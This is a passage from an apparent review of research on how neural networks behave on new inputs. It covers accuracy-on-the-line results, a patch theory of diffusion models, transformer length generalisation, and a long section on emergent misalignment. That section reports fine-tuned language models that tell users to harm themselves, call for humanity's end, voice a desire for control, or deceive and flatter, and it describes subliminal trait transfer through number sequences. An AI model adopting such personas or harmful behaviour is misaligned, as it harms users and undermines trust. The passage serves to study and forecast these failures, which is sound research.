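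The line is straight on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a bell curve's area lies. Suppose a shift lowers every model's score by 0.5 on this scale. A model that was 84% accurate (a score of 1) falls to 69%, while one that was 97.7% accurate (a score of 2) falls only to 93.3%. Researchers can fit the line to a few models, then use another model's ordinary test score to predict its accuracy after the shift.

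But they need labelled examples from the new setting to draw the line, and each shift needs its own line. The line also predicts similar results for models that score alike on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers had almost the same ordinary accuracy, so a line based on that accuracy could not have explained why their results on pixelated pictures differed so much.

Miller and colleagues themselves found that the relation was much weaker for some artificial corruptions of images, and for slides of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Later researchers found cases where it reversed. This could happen with the classifier of water birds and land birds. Suppose that the background gives the right answer for 95% of the original photographs but only 20% of the new ones, and that the bird's body gives the right answer for 90% of both. A model that relies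 on the background for a randomly chosen share p of photographs, and on the body for the rest, is right on (90 + 5p)% of the original photographs and (90 − 70p)% of the new ones. Among such models, those that score higher on the original photographs therefore score lower on the new ones.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse relations of this sort in real data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed these relations by comparing too narrow a selection of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, showed that errors in the training labels combined with irrelevant input features can also make the correlation negative. A high test score is therefore reasonable evidence of how a model will perform under shifts like those where the line held, but a developer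 can't assume that the line holds for a new shift.

### Image generators and patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) predicts individual outputs instead of averages. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. During training, developers fade the training images and mix them with increasing amounts of noise, and the network learns how each pixel should change to undo this.

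For a finite set of training images, the best answer has an exact formula. Given a noisy picture, one calculates the probability that each training image was its source, then moves the picture towards the average of the training images weighted by those probabilities. Each image's weight is proportional to exp(−d²/2v), where d is the distance between the noisy picture and the faded training image, and v is the variance of the noise. If d² is smaller by 1 for one training image than for another, the closer image counts for about 1.6 times as much when v = 1 and about 148 times as much when v = 0.1. As the noise disappears, the closest image dominates the average, and the process ends with an exact copy of it.

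A network that minimised its training loss perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models produce new ones, so something must keep them from reaching that minimum. Kamb and Ganguli identify two properties of convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. One is locality, which means that the output at each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. The other is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, because the network uses the same filters everywhere.

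They then worked out the best answer that a network with these two properties could give. The formula is almost the same, but it compares small patches instead of whole pictures. Each pixel moves towards the centres of similar patches, which can come from any position in any training image. Distant parts of the picture can therefore copy different training images. But patches at the edge draw only on training patches from matching positions, because most networks surround the picture with zeros, which indicate roughly where a pixel near the edge is.

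The finished picture is a mosaic in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. In the simplest example, there are two training images, one all black and one all white, and the patches are three pixels square. A picture is then possible if each pixel has the majority colour of the nine-pixel square around it. Vertical stripes two or more pixels wide qualify, because a pixel at the edge of a black stripe has six black pixels and three white ones in its square. A perfect learner would produce only the two training images, but the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

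Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and a trained network the same starting noise, using 100 noise samples for each dataset, and comparing the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², which is 1 if the prediction is perfect, for the patch formula and for the formula that can only copy whole training images.

| Network and training images | Patch formula | Copying formula |
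|---|---|---|
| ResNet, handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| UNet with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formula also predicts specific mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produce trousers with three legs, and the formula gives three legs for the same starting noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes a leg or not without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

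This is a real prediction of behaviour on new inputs. A half-finished mosaic looks unlike a noisy version of any training image, so the network would almost never have met one in training. However, the researchers have no way to calculate the patch size in advance. It shrinks as the noise falls, and they chose the size at each step that best matched the trained network's behaviour on separate examples. One number per step is far too little information to encode 100 pictures, so the close match can't be due to this adjustment alone. They also can't explain why the fit was better when the network took 150 steps than when it took 20, though this matters less.

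It is also less clear from the theory which restrictions apply. A UNet is a convolutional network that can take in the whole picture. For a UNet trained on faces, a version of the formula without equivariance fitted better (0.90 against 0.85). Eyes and mouths appear in similar places in most photographs of faces, and the network seems to have used their positions. On the other three datasets, UNets did not seem to use position away from the edges, although they could have. The architecture allowed both kinds of solution, and the researchers compared the formulas with the trained networks to find out which kind training had produced.

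The last row of the table shows a more serious limit. Attention, which transformers rely on throughout, violates locality by letting a network combine information from distant parts of an image. Many of the pictures from the network in that row looked as if it had formed a recognisable object from the predicted mosaic, and Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how it does so.

### From short sequences to long ones

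The best-developed theory for transformers concerns sequence length. A transformer trained on short sequences may handle longer ones easily or fail completely, depending on the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to predict which will happen.

Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. Programs can't contain loops, and although they can compare two positions in a sequence or move to the next or previous one, they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has learned its training distribution almost perfectly will probably work on longer sequences if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program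 must exist for the task, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer sequences.

Two versions of a copying task show how this works. In the first, no symbol occurs twice in the sequence to be copied, such as a c d b. After writing c, the model can find the c in the original and write the symbol that follows it, d. A RASP-L program can express this rule, which works at any length. Models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly.

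In the second version, the sequence contains only two symbols, such as a b a b a. After writing an a, the model can't determine which earlier a to look at unless it has kept track of its exact position. Tracking position requires arithmetic that RASP-L doesn't allow, and models failed to copy sequences longer than those in training. Someone judging only by what people find simple would be unlikely to expect the two versions to differ.

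Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make a hard task easier. Deciding whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s, known as parity, normally requires a loop, and transformers did no better than chance on sequences five or more symbols longer than those in training. The researchers labelled the positions and had the model write down a running answer after each 1, so that each step needed only a short program. When the training sequences were longer than 35, most training runs produced models that worked on sequences of length 50. Because the researchers used the conjecture to choose the change, this result is stronger evidence for it than an explanation made up afterwards would be.

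It also supplies a measure of simplicity designed for the architecture, which the explanations of CoinRun lack. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which this measure correctly predicts what a transformer does and a more general measure, based on polynomial degree, does not. They claim that the RASP-L program's existence is a good predictor, but not that the trained weights carry out the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights would at first mix a great many computations together.

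Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length n, this learner takes the transformers that can read up to n symbols and that give the right output on every sequence of up to n/2 symbols. It then picks one that is the simplest, or nearly the simplest, by a stated measure. The theorem identifies the tasks for which this learner eventually gets sequences of length n right as well. They are the tasks that one fixed set of rules can solve at every length, provided the rules use position only in limited ways. For instance, the rules may depend on whether a position is odd or even, or on what is a few places back.

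The theorem holds because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, just as g first differs from f at x = 3. Once the training sequences are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem doesn't give that length. It also assumes a penalty on attention between distant positions. Ordinary training has no such penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect. In their experiments, the theory predicted both successes and failures on a range of tasks.

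Researchers now usually state these results in terms of C-RASP, a more precisely defined language whose programs count the earlier symbols that satisfy a condition and compare the counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what this type of transformer can do, and notes that the guarantees depend on an idealised model of learning.

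That dependence causes problems in practice. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, call C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation they know of, but point to an apparent counterexample. No C-RASP program can compute parity, which is whether the number of a's in a sequence is even. If sequences contain at most k a's, however, a program can check whether the number is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise to longer sequences on this task, but in experiments they fail even for k = 50.

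Zetzsche and colleagues resolve this by asking how much data the learner needs. For two restricted forms of C-RASP, they prove that a number of examples exponential in the size of the program is enough. The program for restricted parity has to list every even number up to k, so its size grows with k, and the bound is exponential in k. Checking whether there are more than k a's only requires storing k, which takes about log k bits, so the bound for that task grows much more slowly. In their experiments, transformers did generalise to longer sequences much better on this second task. However, the bounds give the number of examples sufficient for an ideal learner, not the number a real transformer needs, so they make the failure at k = 50 unsurprising but don't prove that it had to happen. For C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can calculate how long the training sequences must be.

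Length is also an unusually convenient kind of novelty to study, because researchers know the correct rule, the rule stays the same at every length, and they can write a program for it. A developer who wants to know how a language model will respond to an unfamiliar request has none of these advantages.

### Objections to learning mechanics

*Quick Paper Review*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responded to Simon and colleagues' broader claims. The reviewer thought Simon and colleagues had made a better case that some theory would exist than that it would be useful or broad. The reviewer also thought learning mechanics had mainly explained things people already knew. The rules for transferring learning rates were an exception, but researchers could also find them by experiment or derive them from a toy model. According to the reviewer, engineers had not found the academic theories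 useful for large language models.

The reviewer also objected that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. This objection matters more for predicting behaviour in new settings. Kamb and Ganguli's work, which Simon and colleagues cite as an example of what theory can do, partly answers it. The work predicts the individual pictures that particular networks produce and explains how they arise. But it succeeds because two properties of the architecture nearly determine the result, and there is no comparable account of a large language model.

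A commenter argued that the theory's failure to connect with the most advanced models suggested that the important complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replied that the experiment with random labels had already shown in 2016 that a theory must account for what the network is trained to learn, and saw no reason to assume that a theory of data would be more useful. Simon and colleagues think both theories are needed.

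A few days later the reviewer partly changed position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. They had credited μP to one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but learned from further reading that it grew out of years of work on very wide networks, including studies of how signals travel through a network with random weights. This was the kind of research tradition the reviewer had said was missing, one that built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. But they still thought that a theory of why networks generalise, or of which features networks learn, was far from established. They also agreed with a commenter that μP by itself has little relevance to safety.

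Simon and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that the systems that theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models, and they expect closing the gap to take considerable time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" of parts of the process. Examples such as scaling laws and rules for choosing settings are already useful, even though they don't explain a whole model. They also point out that identifying the right basic objects can help other fields, as the discovery of atoms did.

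They answer the objection that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour by saying that deep learning can be studied at three levels, like physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics, the level furthest from questions about a model's goals or personality. They count singular learning theory as another route to the same kind of theory. Mechanistic interpretability would be the biology, connecting the other two levels. Learning mechanics could support interpretability by explaining how mechanisms form during training and by testing common assumptions, such as the assumption that networks represent features as directions in their activations. They expect researchers will probably need to study networks at all three levels.

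## Unexpected generalisation in fine-tuned language models

No theory yet predicts how a large language model will respond to an unfamiliar request. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that such a theory would have to explain, first in a 2025 preprint and then in a journal in 2026. After they fine-tuned a language model on a narrow programming task, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

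### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (as described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was there to exclude nonsense.

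Some of the answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for the end of humanity. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen because they drew interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would answer a new question of the same sort.

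Two controls removed the effect. The model did not become misaligned when the training answers contained secure code. It also did not become broadly misaligned when the answers contained the same insecure code but the users had explicitly asked for it. The second control is more informative because only the requests changed, and the model still learned to write the same programs.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication failed to predict the result. The survey recorded what people expected beforehand, whereas researchers often call a finding surprising after they have seen it. All the explanations below came after the result.

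### How widely the effect occurs

Fine-tuning on bad advice produces emergent misalignment more reliably than fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in four much smaller open models. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice in three areas.

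| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Good advice in the same areas never produced a rate above 0.5%. These figures come from the eight selected questions, so they might exaggerate the problem. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts from outside the training topics and still found rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the rate in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, from zero to 40.7%.

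Insecure code gave much less consistent results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds, while three other models were significantly more misaligned with just one. This is another example of underspecification, since the seed partly determined whether the same model and data produced the effect.

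Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights, and misalignment rose with size across the whole set (a correlation of 0.67). But Vetter and colleagues' models have only 7 to 27 billion weights, so large size isn't necessary when the training data consist of bad advice. The amount of training may also matter. Both teams trained on 5,400 examples, but Vetter and colleagues used smaller batches, so they updated the weights about 340 times, while the other team updated them 43 times. The teams also used different learning rates, and no one has separated the effects of these differences.

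Schreiber and Goldstein think overtraining causes the misalignment. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, these copies had already acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of the 40 steps. If developers stopped there, they would get most of the narrow skill without measurable misalignment. However, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when given adversarial prompts, so stopping early may partly hide the problem.

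A single misalignment rate also does not show what kinds of harm a model does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, across eight models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar difference in GPT-4o, which was more likely to express a desire for control after training on insecure code, and more likely to give harmful advice after training on bad advice. A theory could therefore predict the overall rate correctly and still be wrong about which harmful behaviours the model would show.

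### Bird names and number sequences

Harmless training data can also lead to surprising generalisation. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described what they called "weird generalization". In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by claiming that the United States had 38 states.

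In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that have no visible connection with it. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, and it also developed a preference for owls. This did not happen when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

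Some algebra shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait moves its weights by a small vector d. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights for some input, such as a number sequence. The teacher's output on that input then differs from the student's by about g·d. If the student takes one step of gradient descent on the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of (g·d)g. The dot product of this move with d is the same multiple of (g·d)², which can't be negative. A small enough step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or leaves it where it was if g·d = 0.

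The input can be about anything, because the argument doesn't depend on its meaning. Moving the student towards the teacher's weights tends to move it towards the trait as well. If the student had started from different weights, the difference in output would reflect all the other differences between the models, and matching the teacher's numbers would not move the student towards the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

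### A shared persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a learned dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million features. They ran the model on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations as the model ran.

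In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character that would give such advice, because this lowers the loss, and the character's other habits appear in answers to other questions.

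Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results in their four models. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature that normally responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never had this effect. But only about a fifth of the features selected for their apparent meaning caused misalignment, so a feature's description only weakly predicts what it does.

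These experiments show that activating such a feature is enough to cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning must activate it to have that effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether it must by removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. This is strong evidence that, in this model, broad misalignment depended on those persona directions.

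The directions also seem to exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished model. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful topics ended up with similar directions for misalignment, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something already in the models.

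If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a general tendency, a little good data on any subject should weaken it. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After longer training, though, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had nearly removed the general tendency but left more of the narrow habit.

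A single "evil" direction can't explain all of the misalignment. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt, from megalomania to rigid views about gender. Some features that strongly caused misalignment did not suppress it when researchers subtracted them from a misaligned model. In GPT-4o, no single feature reproduced the mixture of harms that any of the training sets had caused.

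### An easier solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce this narrow solution. They showed that it exists by training a model with a loss that penalised changes to its answers on other subjects. The general solution that ordinary fine-tuning produces was more efficient, because it reached a lower loss for a given size of weight change. It was also more stable, because its loss rose less when the researchers disturbed the weights.

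A model with two weights illustrates efficiency. Let the harmfulness of an answer be 3a + bm, where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight a controls a general tendency to do harm. The factor of 3 represents a strong direction left by pretraining, so a small change in a has a large effect. Both weights start at zero, and the model is trained to produce a harmfulness of 1 on medical questions only.

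The narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 1. Gradient descent instead ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, which fits the medical data just as well (3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1) and has a smaller sum of squared weights (0.1 rather than 1). But this solution gives a harmfulness of 0.9 on every other question. Adding harmless answers on other subjects to the training data would force a to zero and leave only the narrow solution. Like the cubic curves f, g and h, the two solutions fit the original data equally well, and the way the model is written determines which one gradient descent reaches.

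Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether ordinary training can reach a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run with similar or lower training loss but clearly better behaviour elsewhere, and found none. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

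This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learn the task first and become misaligned later. The two results may be compatible, because they measured skill at the task, and the loss can keep falling after a model becomes good at it. The two-weight model doesn't explain the delay by itself, since a and b grow together from the first step, but it could if the general tendency had to pass some threshold before harmful answers appeared.

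The main weakness of this explanation is that Soligo, Turner and colleagues had to train both solutions before they could compare them. Someone with a new dataset would first have to guess which general solution to look for. That guess is easy when the dataset is bad medical advice and the general solution is bad advice about everything, but few people would have thought of "the nineteenth century" as the general solution for a dataset of old bird names.

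### A choice among characters

*The persona selection model*, a post on work at Anthropic, proposes a broader account in which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it talks to users. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, holds that the Assistant remains rooted in the characters learned in pretraining even after later training.

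The post describes this as a Bayesian update, in which each training answer raises the probability of the characters that would have given it and lowers that of the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant initially has a 99% probability of being well-meaning and competent, a 0.8% probability of being careless but harmless, and a 0.2% probability of being malicious. The competent character puts an unrequested security flaw in 1% of its programs, and the other two put one in half of theirs. After training on three flawed programs, the probability is below 0.1% for the competent character, about 80% for the careless one, and about 20% for the malicious one.

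If the user had asked for a flaw, all three characters would have supplied one about equally often, so the same programs would have left the probabilities of the characters unchanged. This explains the control in which users requested insecure code. The result with bird names also fits this explanation, because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Wang and colleagues also found that, after training that rewarded incorrect answers, some reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

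The example also shows why it is hard to use this account to predict how often the model will give harmful answers. Training on more flawed programs doesn't change the four-to-one ratio between the careless character and the malicious one, because both predict the flaws equally well. The frequency of harmful answers therefore depends on the ratio left by pretraining, which no one knows how to measure. The training data leave the character underspecified, much as the CoinRun agents' training left their goal underspecified.

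A suitable character is also easy to find once the result is known. If the bird-name experiment had produced a model that talked like a modern ornithologist, the account could have explained that too.

### Where the explanations disagree

The three accounts can all be partly true. The network could store a character as a persona feature, and that feature could make the general solution easy to learn. But the accounts emphasise different causes, so they lead to different predictions.

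If a few persona directions produce emergent misalignment, blocking them should prevent it, as it did in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The persona selection model doesn't require this result, because a network could spread a character over so many features that no small set would be essential. The explanation based on ease of learning doesn't require it either, because blocking one direction might have led training to the next easiest general solution.

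If ease of learning is the cause, researchers should be able to predict the outcome from how much the weights must change and how sensitive the loss is to disturbance. This should hold even for networks that don't simulate characters, such as image classifiers. Neither prediction follows from the other two explanations.

If training chooses among characters, what the model learns from an answer depends on what the answer implies about whoever gives it. The model should therefore learn different things from the same answer when the request changes, and it did. Plain statements about the Assistant should also work as evidence. In one experiment the post describes, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin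 doing so.

Other results fit this account less well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how pretraining text depicted AI. Some of the resulting models behaved much better at first, but harmful fine-tuning misaligned all of them. If the better pretraining had made malicious characters ten times rarer relative to careless ones, the 20% share in the example above would have fallen to about 2%. The account could still be right if pretraining had made both kinds rarer by the same factor, which would leave their ratio unchanged.

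Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. One could reply that, unlike an answer to a user, a story about a villain is not evidence about the Assistant.

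Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference. Zhang and colleagues' results point towards the format. They fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to a chemistry forum, and these did cause broad misalignment. Even the highest-rated answers caused some, though less than the lowest-rated ones, which is odd if a good answer is evidence of a good character. Further training may cause part of the effect by eroding a model's earlier safety training.

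Subliminal learning is even harder to explain in terms of characters. If sequences of numbers contained evidence about who wrote them, a student from a different base model should be able to use it too. But the teacher and student must start from the same weights, which favours an explanation based on the weights, like the algebra above. Emergent misalignment doesn't have this restriction, since the same harmful datasets affect models from different families.

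Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, datasets and training methods, so no one has tested the explanations directly against each other.

### Forecasting the effect from the training data

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a method for predicting unexpected generalisation before training a model, based on what they call persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait such as "evil", they instruct a model to display the trait in some conversations and avoid it in others. They then subtract the average activation in the second group from the average in the first.

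To assess a dataset, they then compare each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. They project both answers' activations onto the vector, which measures how far each lies in the direction of the trait. The forecast depends on the average difference:

projection difference = average of [(h_training − h_own) · v] / |v|.

Here v is the persona vector, and h_training and h_own are the average activations on the training answer and the model's own answer. Suppose the training answers in two datasets both have an average projection of 3.0 onto v. One dataset contains medical advice, for which the model's own answers average 0.5, so the difference is 2.5. The other contains dialogue for crime novels, for which the model's own answers average 2.8, so the difference is 0.2. The first dataset should change the model far more, although the training answers in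 both look equally "evil".

Chen and colleagues found that datasets with larger differences produced more of the trait after fine-tuning, and that the method could also identify individual harmful examples. This comes close to the forecast a developer needs, because it can be made before the model trains on the data. But the developer has to choose the traits in advance, and one who checked the bird names for evil, flattery and invented facts would have had no reason to add a vector for living in the nineteenth century.

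Other methods predict which questions a model will answer harmfully after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations before fine-tuning it, using 320 questions that test for harmful answers and 1,414 everyday ones. From these activations they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the model's answers would be after fine-tuning. But to fit the prediction, they needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions. The method can therefore extend a test to more questions, but it can't assess a dataset before a model has been fine-tuned on it.

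Internal measurements can also give developers a warning when ordinary tests show no misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with different proportions of good and bad answers. The model became misaligned when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code caused even mild misalignment only when it made up 75% of the coding answers. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Wang and colleagues point out that their task was relatively easy because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

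### Influence functions

Another approach starts from individual training examples. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give the classical formula as

influence of example i on output φ = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ_i.

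Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, and ∇φ is the gradient of the output, both with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the gradient from one example into how far the weights would move before the gradients from the rest of the data balanced it.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w for every example. The training values are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared error, so training sets w to the mean, 3. The slope of the loss on the third example is 3 − 6 = −3, the total curvature is 3, and the output is w itself, so the influence of that example is −(−3)/3 = 1. If it counted for 10% more, the prediction would rise by about 0.1. By the same estimate, removing it should lower the prediction by about 1, to 2. Retraining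 on the other two values would actually give their mean, 1.5, so the estimate has the right sign but is less accurate for a large change.

H usually has no inverse in a neural network, because some changes to the weights leave the training loss the same. The usual remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the current weights. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that such remedies change what the formula estimates, so it no longer gives the effect of removing an example and retraining. The formula also assumes that the network was trained until the loss stopped falling, which rarely happens. For a language model, H is also far too large to compute, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found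 that the influential examples for larger models tended to be related to a query more abstractly.

Kreer and colleagues avoid H by using a probability distribution over weights near the trained ones, which favours weights with a low training loss. This is the same device that researchers use to estimate the local learning coefficient. The Bayesian influence is then

−Cov(ℓ_i(w), φ(w)).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the output tends to be higher where the loss on an example is lower, giving that example more weight should raise the output. In the example with three numbers, and with no penalty for moving away from the trained weight, w has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1/3. The covariance is −3 × 1/3 = −1, so the influence is again 1. An advantage of this method is that the covariance exists even where H has no inverse. Researchers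 can estimate it by taking many small random steps around the trained weights and recording the output and the loss.

The best test of either version is to retrain a model many times on random parts of the data and compare the results with the predictions. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method matched the best classical one. It did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of sampling the weights properly. For larger language models, they compared only how much computation the methods needed, because retraining would have required too much.

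Independent tests on language models have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that classical methods performed poorly in most settings. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test with models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without any examples of a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Comparing the two let them check that the first model had learned the pattern or fact from the removed examples. They then tested whether three classical methods identified those examples as influential. On average the methods found relevant text, but it did not always contain the pattern or fact itself, and the results varied with subject, method and model size.

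Emergent misalignment is also difficult to forecast because it results from thousands of examples acting together. Forecasting it means adding up their separate influences, which works only if the output changes roughly in proportion to the amount of bad data. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at zero with 5% bad data and rose only at higher proportions, so an estimate based on the model's initial rate would probably have missed the effect. The activation of the toxic persona feature had already changed at 5%, which makes it a better output to use in the formula. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence for a similar choice from Kowal and colleagues, who found that measuring influence on an internal concept identified the examples behind a trait more directly than measuring influence on the loss.

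## The argument from internal mechanism to behaviour on new inputs

Persona vectors and influence functions help developers forecast behaviour that they already know to look for. A full account of how a network computes its answers could in principle do more, because it would let someone work out the network's answer to an input that nobody has tried.

### Four premises

Suppose researchers study the classifier of water birds and land birds and find that it detects webbed feet, then raises its score for "water bird". They predict that it will correctly classify a duck on a lawn, although every duck in the training photographs was on water. The prediction follows if four premises are true:

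1. The network really uses the mechanism that the researchers found.
2. The same mechanism operates on the new input.
3. The features that the mechanism reads still mean what they meant before.
4. No other mechanism overrides it.

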